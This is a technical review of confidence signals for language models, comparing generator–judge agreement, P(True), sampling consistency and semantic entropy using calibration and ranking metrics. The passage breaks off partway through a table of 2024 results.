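# Agreement between a language model's generated and judged answers as a measure of uncertainty

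## The question, and how confidence signals are scored

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. The output reads fluently whether it is right or wrong, so people who rely on these models want a numerical estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. Such an estimate is a confidence signal, and the field of designing and testing these signals is called uncertainty quantification.

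Several signals of a model's confidence already exist. Sampling consistency is how often the same answer comes back when a user asks the model the same question repeatedly, and semantic entropy is how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Verbalized confidence is the confidence the model states in words or numbers when asked. A user can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability the model assigns to the word "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this probability P(True). Another possible signal is the agreement between the answers a model gives and the answers it accepts as correct when shown them.

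### One model, two modes

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the city where Barack Obama was born. In the generating mode, a user asks a model the question and takes its answer, which the model may compose freely or choose by ranking a list of cities. In the judging mode, the user presents the question with one candidate answer, such as "Honolulu" or "Chicago", and asks whether that answer is correct. Only the prompt differs between the two modes, since the network and the fact at issue are the same. Many papers call the model a generator in its generating mode and a discriminator, validator or verifier in its judging mode.

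The answers a model generates can disagree with its judgments of those answers. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7+8 is, but "False" to the prompt "7+8=15, True or False". That particular error is specific to models of that time, but the inconsistency has persisted. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, start from the premise that even frontier models may give an answer a high probability and then judge it incorrect, or do the reverse.

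This kind of conflict does not show which mode has gone wrong. Jacob and colleagues point out that generation can fail when the model spreads its probability over several contradictory answers, and that judging can fail because the model's probabilities are off or because a small change of wording changes the verdict. Conflicts can also occur when neither mode has failed. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model will produce "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though both are correct. Rodriguez and colleagues use this case, and the pair "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", to show that a model can correctly give an answer a low generating probability and still confidently judge it to be right. Generation has to divide a total probability of 1 among all the acceptable answers, while judging can give nearly 1 to each of them.

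Theory gives some reason to hope that judging an answer might catch errors made in generating it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that producing valid text is in a sense harder than recognising it, because producing an answer implicitly requires deciding whether each candidate is valid. They prove that the rate at which a pretrained model generates errors is at least about twice its error rate on a yes/no test of validity, minus some correction terms. But the test in this theorem counts a string as valid if the model's probability of generating it is above a cut-off, and the model is never asked to judge the string. Both error rates therefore come from the same generating probabilities, and the theorem leaves open whether separately asking the model if an answer is correct would draw out any information that those probabilities lack.

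The open question is whether a model's judgment of its own answer adds anything to the other signals of its confidence. Suppose a model gives the same answer in nine samples out of ten and states that it is 90% sure. Someone then shows it the answer, and it replies "True". If the model endorses nearly everything it repeats, this reply tells us little about whether the answer is correct. The reply is informative if the model sometimes rejects an answer that it keeps giving, and rejects wrong ones more readily than right ones. Phalod (2026) makes a similar point in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, arguing that a verification pass justifies its extra computation only if it improves on signals that come with the answer anyway. The reply "True" is only the simplest form of agreement. One can also check whether the model's top choice is the same when generating and when judging, or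 whether its two sets of scores rise and fall together.

### Three kinds of case

Whether the verdict helps is likely to depend on what sort of mistake the model is making.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the word confabulation only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is incorrect, under identical instructions. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and received 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

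A repeated error is a wrong answer that the model gives in most or all samples, such as "Sydney" whenever anyone asks for the capital of Australia. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such errors from confabulation and mention common misconceptions in the training data as one source of them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a strict definition of what they call a "self-consistent error". They take the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token, and draw fifteen more samples with some randomness. If the greedy answer is wrong and all sixteen answers mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent; if even one sample differs, it is "inconsistent". The rule is easy to apply but rather brittle, because confabulation and repeated error differ only in degree. If a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.95 on each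 independent draw, all fifteen draws give that answer with probability 0.95^15, or about 0.46, so more often than not the rule would class this repeated error with the arbitrary ones.

A known unknown is a question that should be recognisable as one that the model, or anyone, cannot answer. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) collects questions that have no definitive answer, such as which stock will perform best over ten years or what the exact weight of a watermelon is. Its six categories include the future, unsolved problems, false assumptions and ambiguity. Some of these questions look ordinary. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests of whether models decline to answer when they should, gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much Prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg, which can't be answered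 without the dog's weight. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates questions like this one, which lack a unique answer because they are ambiguous or missing information, from questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. The dog's owner needs to be asked for the weight, while someone who asks for an obscure fact needs a search engine.

The categories overlap because known unknowns are a kind of question, while the other two are kinds of wrong answer. The birthday question is a known unknown for DeepSeek-V3 and can also lead it to confabulate. The prompt even told the model to respond only if it knew.

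Resampling exposes a confabulation almost by definition, because the answers vary from sample to sample. Counting matching samples cannot distinguish a repeated error from a fact the model knows well, so any signal that detects the error must come from elsewhere. The model's judgment of its answers is an obvious candidate. On a known unknown, the model may give varied answers or repeat one stock reply, and asking it to judge an answer is also awkward. Every number of milligrams is a wrong answer to the dog's owner, but a judge that assumes a typical weight for the dog may well accept one.

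### Calibration

To score a confidence signal, researchers need a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Let n be the number of answers. For each answer, let c be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the confidence that the signal assigns to it.

A signal is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies: of all the answers to which it assigns 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

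ECE = Σ over bins of (answers in bin / n) × |share right − average confidence|

A score of zero means perfect calibration. The score depends somewhat on how the predictions are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, while *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration in deep learning generally, uses fifteen bins of equal width.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

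Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − c)²

A lower score is better, and a signal that assigns 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. The score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, a standard decomposition that *VOLTA* also reports. Uncertainty depends only on the accuracy of the answers and equals a(1 − a) for accuracy a. Resolution measures how far the signal separates answers with different chances of being right. Reliability is a calibration error, so despite its name, a smaller value is better.

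### Ranking and selective prediction

Often, confidence doesn't need to be a true probability, as long as right answers get more of it than wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates the two. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as indifferent to calibration. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves it the same.

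In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. To compute the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), one sorts the answers from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on up to the whole set, and averages these rates. A lower AURC is better. Farquhar and colleagues use AURAC, which tracks the accuracy of the remaining answers instead of their error rate, so higher is better.

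These scores can disagree completely about the same signal. Take 100 answers of which 70 are right, and two invented signals:

| Signal | ECE (ten equal-width bins) | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 for right answers, 0.98 for wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.05 |

The constant signal is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one answer from another. (Its AURC is calculated with ties in random order.) The sharp signal ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but anyone who read its values as probabilities would trust thirty wrong answers at 98%. The Brier score, which combines calibration with discrimination, is better for the constant signal (lower is better). The uncertainty term is 0.21 for both signals. The constant signal has no resolution and no calibration error, so its score stays at 0.21. The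 sharp signal has the highest possible resolution, 0.21, which cancels the uncertainty, but its calibration error brings its score to 0.29.

Poor calibration is less serious than poor ranking because it is easy to repair. If a signal gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, a developer can learn this from some marked answers and replace the values with 1 and 0, which brings both ECE and the Brier score to zero. But no relabelling can extract a ranking from a signal that is always 0.7. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly uses separate data to map each raw score to an error probability before computing ECE and the Brier score, and reports a constant prediction for comparison. That comparison matters more as models improve. When 95% of the answers are right, a constant 0.95 has a Brier score of under 0.05,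 which looks excellent even though a constant cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The ranking scores are therefore the first to check when asking whether agreement carries information.

Two rankings can have the same AUROC but very different AURC. Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. One ranking puts a wrong answer first, followed by all seven right ones and then the other two wrong ones. Another has four right, one wrong, one right, two wrong and two right. Each ranking gets 14 of the 21 pairs in order, so AUROC is 0.67 for both. But AURC is 0.32 for the first ranking, slightly worse than the 0.30 expected from a random order, and 0.17 for the second. An error at the top counts toward the error rate at every level of coverage, including the low levels that a careful user would choose. A wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample and also endorses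 could easily rank first.

A weakness of AURC is that it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the signal. If nine of ten answers are right, a signal that ranks at random has an expected AURC of 0.10, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.18 a perfect signal gets when only five are right. Signals can therefore be compared safely only on the same set of answers or after a correction. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), for example, places the curve between random rejection and an oracle that rejects every wrong answer first.

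AUROC is less sensitive to overall accuracy, but it depends on which wrong answers are in the set. Because it is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers, the overall AUROC is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, measured against the same right answers. Suppose a signal reaches 0.9 against confabulations and 0.5 against repeated errors, and four in five wrong answers are confabulations. The overall AUROC is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is respectable even though the signal does no better than chance on a fifth of the wrong answers. If a better model makes fewer confabulations but as many repeated errors, so that the two kinds are equally common, the overall AUROC drops to 0.70 even though the AUROC for each kind is unchanged.

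## What agreement between generated and judged answers means

Researchers measure the agreement between a model's two modes in at least three ways, and a model can pass one test while failing another. Given a question and a set of candidate answers, the model in its generating mode (the "generator") gives each candidate a score, which may be the share of samples containing that answer or the probability of producing it. In its judging mode (the "judge"), the same model gives each candidate a second score, the probability of replying "yes" when asked whether the candidate is correct.

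- Acceptance means that the judge says yes to the answer the generator produced, which usually requires a judging score above one half.
- Top-choice match means that the same candidate has the highest generating score and the highest judging score.
- Score correlation is the correlation coefficient between the two sets of scores over all the candidates. It is 1 if they rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

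Suppose that a model's samples divide among answers A, B, C and D in the shares 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Three invented judges show how the measures come apart:

| Judge's scores for A, B, C, D | Acceptance of A | Top-choice match | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | yes | no | 0.84 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | no | yes | 0.98 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | yes | yes | −0.05 |

In the top row, the judge accepts A but scores B higher. The correlation is still high because both modes put A and B well above C and D. In the middle row, the judge ranks the candidates almost exactly as the generator does but scores them all too low to accept any. In the bottom row, the judge accepts A and ranks it highest, but it also gives high scores to C and D, which the generator hardly ever produces.

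Judging scores don't have to add up to 1, so a judge can accept two contradictory answers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) deliberately produced this state, which they call "multi-verse". They trained open models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then on versions with a different answer. The models switched to generating the new answer, but in judging mode they confirmed both the new answer and the old one.

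A milder form appears in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort produced the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues infer that if two people brought it different scores for a game, one of them correct, it would accept only the correct score in 70% of disputes, only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in 10% and neither in 17.6%. They get these percentages by multiplying the measured rates, which assumes that the verdicts on the two scores are independent. Near misses are harder for the judge than random errors. When the question was which song held a given chart position in a given week, models were less likely to reject a song that held that position a week earlier or later than they were to reject a random song from the top ten.

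If a question has only one right answer, top-choice match checks whether the judge ranks the generated answer above the alternatives, which acceptance doesn't check. It doesn't check whether the judge would accept that answer. It also needs a list of alternatives, and it isn't meaningful when several answers are right. For example, when the question is to name a noble gas, the generator's top choice may be helium and the judge's may be neon by a small margin, without any disagreement about which elements are noble gases.

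### A judge that always says yes

Acceptance also has a more basic flaw. A model that replies "yes" whenever someone asks if an answer is correct accepts everything it generates and scores 100%. Li and colleagues reject the plain definition for this reason and use two designs in which a model that always gives the same reply scores only about 50%.

One design asks the generator for either a correct or an incorrect answer, chosen at random. The judge sees the answer without that instruction, and the pair is consistent if the judge says "true" to an answer that was meant to be correct or "false" to one that was meant to be incorrect. In the other design, used on trivia questions, the model writes a correct answer and a misleading one, for example "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name. The judge sees them as options A and B in random order, and the pair is consistent if the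 judge picks the one that the model offered as correct.

Both designs stop a judge that always says yes from scoring well, but they also change what the test measures. When the order is randomised, the test checks for a matching top choice between two candidates instead of acceptance of a single answer. When correctness is randomised, the model must also be able to write a wrong answer on request. If it is asked for a wrong sum but gives the right one, and then judges that sum to be true, the pair counts as inconsistent even though the judgement is correct.

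In tests run in June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average over five tasks. Alpaca-30B, an open model of the period, averaged 59.9% over six tasks, or 61.5% over the five that both models attempted. GPT-4's consistency varied widely by task. It was 95.3% on trivia, 62.0% on a task that required changing one number in an equation to reach a new total, and 52.0% on a task in which a persona conflicted with an instruction. These rates are out of date, since far stronger models have replaced all the ones that Li and colleagues tested.

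For newer models there are figures from Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, who ran twelve tests on ten models. In each test the model produces something with a required property and then judges or solves its own product. It might give an example of a concept, or rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right option. Guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, so they adjust each rate for chance:

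adjusted rate = (raw rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

A score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On this scale, the 2023 averages would be about 0.52 for GPT-4 and 0.20 for Alpaca. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 when judging its own examples of a concept but only 0.31 when solving its own "none of the above" questions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.13 on the same two tests. The lower figures are rough, with standard errors of 0.21 and 0.16, but the drops are too large for noise to explain. A model's rate of agreement with itself depends heavily on what it has to generate and how the judging question is asked.

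### Correlation over all candidates

Li and colleagues test only answers that the model itself has produced. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that a consistent model's generation and judgment scores should correlate across all candidates, including those it rarely generates, since people also use models to judge answers from elsewhere. For example, the small open model Gemma-2-2B favors "yes" when asked if poodles are mammals, but it gives "mammal" so low a probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of" that the pair ranks 554th among the paper's examples. An acceptance test would almost never find this case. The opposite happens with olives, where "fruit" is the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet the same model answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

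*RankAlign* compares log-odds instead of raw probabilities:

judge's log-odds = log( P("yes") / P("no") )

generator's log-odds = log( P(answer) / (1 − P(answer)) )

P("yes") and P("no") each sum the probabilities of several spellings of the word, and P(answer) is the probability of the answer's first token. Log-odds matter here because most candidates have tiny generating probabilities, which are hard to tell apart on the raw scale. The gap between 0.001 and 0.01 is about as large in log-odds as the gap between 0.1 and 0.5. In the invented example with judging scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, switching to log-odds raises the correlation slightly, from 0.84 to 0.88.

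In real models, correlation can be high when acceptance is low, and vice versa. On questions about which category a thing belongs to, Llama-3.2-3B had a correlation of 0.785 but accepted only 5% of the answers it generated. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Gemma-2-2B accepted 81% of its answers with a correlation of 0.19. Adding a constant to all of a judge's log-odds doesn't change the correlation, so a judge strongly biased towards "no" can still rank candidates much as the generator does.

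A high correlation can also arise because both modes are accurate. Gemma-2-2B's correlation on the category questions was 0.76 over all pairs, but 0.55 among the correct pairs and 0.45 among the incorrect ones. Much of the overall correlation therefore arises because both modes usually score true statements above false ones. A higher correlation also does not necessarily mean a better judge. *RankAlign* proposes training the judge to rank pairs of answers as the generator does. This training raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.94, but the judge's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.94.

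### Separating correctness from frequency

The case of helium and oganesson points to a deeper problem with correlating the two scores. The probability that a model generates an answer depends on how common the answer is, as well as on whether the model judges it correct. Even a model that makes no mistakes could therefore show no correlation over the noble gases alone. In their 2026 paper on validator-to-generator alignment, Rodriguez and colleagues raise this objection to the measure in RankAlign and derive a different relation between the two scores.

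They start from an idealised agent that is unsure which answers are right. Each belief it might hold marks every candidate as right or wrong, and the agent gives each belief some probability. Its judging probability for an answer, J, is the total probability of the beliefs that mark the answer as right. To produce a correct answer, the agent draws a belief at random according to these probabilities and then chooses among the answers that the belief marks as right, with some answers more likely than others. To produce an incorrect answer on request, it draws a belief in the same way and chooses among the answers marked as wrong. Let G be the probability that it produces a particular answer when the request is for a correct one, and G′ the probability when the request is for an incorrect one. Then:

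G = J × (average chance of choosing the answer when the agent believes it right)

G′ = (1 − J) × (average chance of choosing the answer when the agent believes it wrong)

Dividing one equation by the other gives

J / (1 − J) = (G / G′) × r

where r is the average chance in the equation for G′ divided by the average chance in the equation for G. If an answer's familiarity affects both choices equally, r is 1, and the judge's log-odds equal log G − log G′. The generating score that ought to track the judge is thus the log-probability of an answer as a correct reply minus its log-probability as an incorrect one.

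Suppose the agent is 99% sure that helium is a noble gas and equally sure about oganesson. Whether it is looking for a right answer or a wrong one, it picks helium with probability 0.4 and oganesson with probability 0.001 whenever they are eligible. G is then 0.396 for helium and 0.00099 for oganesson, a ratio of 400 to 1. G′ is 0.004 for helium and 0.00001 for oganesson, which is also a ratio of 400 to 1. The difference in frequency therefore cancels in G/G′, which is 99 for both elements. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to the correct judging probability of 99%.

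Rodriguez and colleagues cannot measure r and assume that it is close to 1, which is doubtful if taken literally. There are seven noble gases and an enormous number of things that aren't noble gases, so any particular answer should be much less likely to be picked from the wrong answers than from the right ones. This would matter only if r varied between candidates, since a constant shift in the log-odds leaves the correlation within a question unchanged, and nobody has checked whether it does vary. A real model also lacks the agent's coherent beliefs and has had little training in producing wrong answers on request.

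The correction can still be tried without any further training. One version subtracts the answer's log-probability under a prompt for an incorrect answer. A cheaper version subtracts its log-probability with no question at all. Rodriguez and colleagues tested both on IFEval (following explicit instructions), HumanEval (writing Python functions) and a task of naming members of a category. They used Gemma-4-31b-it for HumanEval and Gemma-2-9b-it for the other two. Each cell gives the correlation with the judge, followed by the AUROC of the generating score at separating right answers from wrong ones:

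| Generating score | IFEval | HumanEval | Category members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.163 / 0.575 | 0.341 / 0.657 | 0.315 / 0.669 |
| Minus score as an incorrect answer | 0.253 / 0.645 | 0.385 / 0.711 | 0.480 / 0.812 |
| Minus score without the question | 0.440 / 0.810 | 0.224 / 0.729 | 0.500 / 0.777 |

Much of the apparent disagreement on IFEval and the category task was therefore due to frequency. In Rodriguez and colleagues' figures for HumanEval, subtracting the score without the question lowered the correlation from 0.341 to 0.224, although they write that both corrections improve both measures on every task. The AUROC rose, so the corrected generator scores separated right programs from wrong ones better while agreeing less with the judge's scores.

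### The consensus game

Jacob and colleagues reduce the disagreement between the two modes rather than measure it. They adjust the two sets of scores until the scores largely agree, then take the top-scoring answer. They set this up as a game between a generator and a judge over a fixed list of candidate answers.

At the start, a fair coin sets a "correctness parameter" v to either "correct" or "incorrect". Only the generator sees v, and it picks one candidate from the list. The judge sees the candidate but not v, and guesses which value v had. Both players receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let G(y | v) be the probability that the generator picks candidate y given v, and J(v | y) the probability that the judge guesses v given y. Each player's expected payoff is then

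payoff = ½ × Σ over v and y of G(y | v) × J(v | y)

This formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. Suppose that for Barack Obama's birthplace the generator always picks "Nairobi" when v is "correct" and "Honolulu" when v is "incorrect", while the judge guesses "correct" when it sees "Nairobi" and "incorrect" when it sees "Honolulu". The judge is then right about v every time, and both players get the maximum score of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and it gives them the same score as the equilibrium in which they agree on Honolulu. Jacob and colleagues use this example to show that agreement isn't enough.

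Their remedy is a penalty for moving away from what the language model said at the outset. The generator maximises

payoff − λ × KL(G ‖ G₁)

where G₁ is its initial policy, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The judge has a matching penalty for leaving its own initial policy, J₁. Both initial policies come from the language model. For G₁, the model scores each candidate after the prompt "Answer:" and again after "Incorrect Answer:", and each score is divided by the sum of the two before the policy is normalised over the candidates. Common answers gain under both prompts, so this step removes some of the effect of frequency, much as the 2026 correction does. J₁ starts from the model's probability that each candidate is correct or incorrect, with a similar normalisation across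 the candidates.

The players then adjust their policies over many rounds. After t rounds, the generator computes how well the judge's past behaviour has supported each candidate,

Q(y | v) = (1 / 2t) × Σ over past rounds of J(v | y)

and sets its next policy in proportion to

exp[ (Q(y | v) + λ log G₁(y | v)) / (1/(ηt) + λ) ]

where η is a learning rate. The judge does the same with the roles reversed. Each new policy is thus a compromise between what the other player has been doing and what the language model originally preferred. In the experiments λ and η are both 0.1, and the game runs for 5,000 rounds. As t grows, 1/(ηt) shrinks towards zero and the generator's policy approaches G₁ × exp(Q/λ), rescaled to add up to 1. Since Q lies between 0 and ½, full support from the judge can multiply a candidate's weight by as much as e⁵, or about 148, relative to a candidate with no support.

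The penalty therefore excludes the Nairobi equilibrium only if the model initially favours Honolulu. In an invented case with just these two candidates, both initial policies favour Nairobi as the correct answer by 60 to 40 and Honolulu as the incorrect one by the same margin. With the settings above, the update rule raises both players' probability for Nairobi to about 0.99. It has turned two mild and possibly related mistakes into near-certainty, and the 0.99 depends more on the choice of λ than on any evidence about Obama. The final scores may still be good for choosing an answer, but they cannot be read as the probability that it is right.

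Jacob and colleagues measure how accurately their method chooses answers but not its calibration, so their experiments don't show whether answers with a stronger consensus are more likely to be right. The accuracy gains are sometimes large. On the harder questions of ARC, a school science test, LLaMA-13B scored 51.9% when it ranked options by generating probability, 48.5% when it ranked them by judging score and 61.4% after the game. However, multiplying the two initial policies together without playing the game also gave 61.4%, so the gain on that benchmark seems to come from the normalisation. The game helped more on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where it raised LLaMA-7B's score from 35.8% with the simple product to 39.9%, although the judge's initial ranking alone reached 40.4%.

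The advantage almost disappears in the comparison with repeated sampling, which is the most relevant one for uncertainty. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, each method used 20 sampled solutions. LLaMA-13B got 22.5% right by majority vote and 23.0% with the judge's scores from the game, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five runs. It also got 22.5% with the generator's scores from the game. LLaMA-13B is a weak model by present standards, and such close results give no reason to think that the judge added much information beyond the vote.

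### Agreement rates and agreement on one answer

In the same experiments, the generator's and the judge's first choices before the game differed on 38% to 69% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The highest figure was for LLaMA-7B on the four-option questions of MMLU, where two independent random choices would differ 75% of the time. This rate describes LLaMA-7B overall, so it can't show whether the model's answer to a particular question is right. Agreement can help judge a particular answer only if it varies from one answer to the next and is more common when the answer is right.

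The overall agreement rate doesn't show whether a model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 70 of them right, and accept 90. If it accepts 63 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, then 70% of the accepted answers are right, and so are 70% of the rejected ones. The verdict then carries no information about correctness, and its AUROC is 0.5. If the model instead accepts all 70 right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 78% of the accepted answers are right and every rejected answer is wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. The agreement rate is 90% in both cases. A model that accepts all 100 answers has a perfect agreement rate, but its verdict is useless as a confidence signal because it is the same for every answer.

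Comparing whole models can make agreement look like a bad sign. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their models' agreement scores with how often each model repeated errors from a catalogue of clinician-confirmed medical errors, grouped by concept, such as triage. Over 440 model-concept pairs, higher agreement went with more of these errors, even after they controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions (regression coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036). The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66) once they allowed each model its own baseline. Models with higher agreement therefore tended to repeat more of the errors, but within one model, agreement on a concept did not predict errors on that concept. The comparison between models includes only ten models. The result within models isn't a direct test of agreement as a confidence signal either, because the agreement scores and the medical errors came from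 different questions.

Each form of agreement can in principle give a value for a single question. Acceptance gives a yes or no, and its graded version is P(True). Top-choice match also gives a yes or no, and one could grade it by the gap between the judge's two highest scores. Score correlation is harder to use for a single question. *RankAlign* pools candidates from many questions into one coefficient, which doesn't measure agreement on any one question. Rodriguez and colleagues compute a separate coefficient for each prompt before averaging, but this needs several candidates per question. With only three or four, a small change in one score can change the coefficient a lot.

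Li and colleagues found that, on their trivia task, the questions on which the two modes agreed had an exact-match score (the share of answers that match the reference text) 10% higher than the rest. Agreement was therefore informative about single answers, at least for the models of 2023. But they did not compare it with a count of repeated answers, which might have picked out the same questions, because a well-known fact is likely both to appear in most samples and to be judged correct.

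## Sampling consistency and semantic entropy, and how well they detect confabulations

Counting how often a model repeats an answer is the simplest alternative to asking it to judge that answer. If eight of ten samples are "Canberra", the sampling consistency of "Canberra" is 0.8.

A program can compare sampled answers character by character when they are numbers or option letters. Sentences are harder to compare, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, worded differently. Semantic entropy therefore begins with a rule for deciding which samples mean the same thing.

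### From samples to an entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Born in Honolulu" entails "born in Hawaii", but not the reverse, so these answers go in different groups. A smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, checks both directions. The procedure takes the sampled answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

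The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ over groups of P(group) × ln P(group)

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two "Paris" answers, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, so most of the original entropy came from differences in wording.

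The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers come out as very improbable. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is called length normalisation. Farquhar and colleagues say this has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. Researchers then often rescale the group totals to add up to 1. The 2023 estimator, as printed, averages −ln P over the groups with equal weight. In the Paris example that would give 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the unlikely "London" would count as much as "Paris". Farquhar and colleagues corrected this in their 2024 estimator and report that the new formula gave much better results.

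A simpler version ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group. It works with any model that returns text. Suppose that ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Suppose ten sampled answers are grouped by meaning. If the groups have 6 and 4 members, the entropy is 0.67 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). If the groups have 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 members, the entropy is 0.31 + 4 × 0.23 = 1.23 nats. The largest group has a share of 0.6 in both cases, but the second has higher entropy, indicating more uncertainty, because the other four answers also differ from one another in meaning.

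That extra sensitivity can mislead. Ten samples that split 5–5 have an entropy of only 0.69 nats, lower than in either example, even though the leading answer has less support. When the samples form at most two groups, the entropy depends only on the larger group's share, so the two signals rank questions identically.

Semantic entropy also scores a question rather than any one answer to it. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish such scores from those for a specific question-answer pair. If ten samples form groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the user sees. Sampling consistency would be 0.6 for the answer that six samples gave and 0.1 for the answer that only one gave. A model's verdict on a proposed answer also scores a question-answer pair, so it is more comparable to sampling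 consistency than to semantic entropy.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on open models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a supplied paragraph. With ten samples per question from the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-normalised entropy without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping helped only modestly.

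The number of groups alone was a fair signal of whether the model's answer was right. On TriviaQA the samples formed 1.89 groups on average when the answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong, and the count had an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA the averages were 1.27 and 1.77, and the AUROC was only 0.66. With so few groups per question, semantic entropy on CoQA must often have added little to the share of samples in the largest group.

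The method depends on two automatic judgements, which Kuhn and colleagues checked by hand. On 300 samples from each dataset, the entailment model's judgements of whether answers meant the same thing matched theirs roughly 93% of the time for TriviaQA and 95% for CoQA. The automatic marking of answers as right or wrong matched human marking for 96% of 200 TriviaQA answers and 89% of 200 CoQA answers.

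In their 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues asked six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to answer in whole sentences. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (school maths problems). They withheld the supporting passages that come with some of these datasets, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. GPT-3.5 grouped the samples and GPT-4 marked the answers, after the researchers had checked both steps against human judgement.

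Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

| Signal | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | ten samples, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | the list of samples, a proposed answer and up to 20 marked examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | the samples' probabilities, without grouping | 0.691 |
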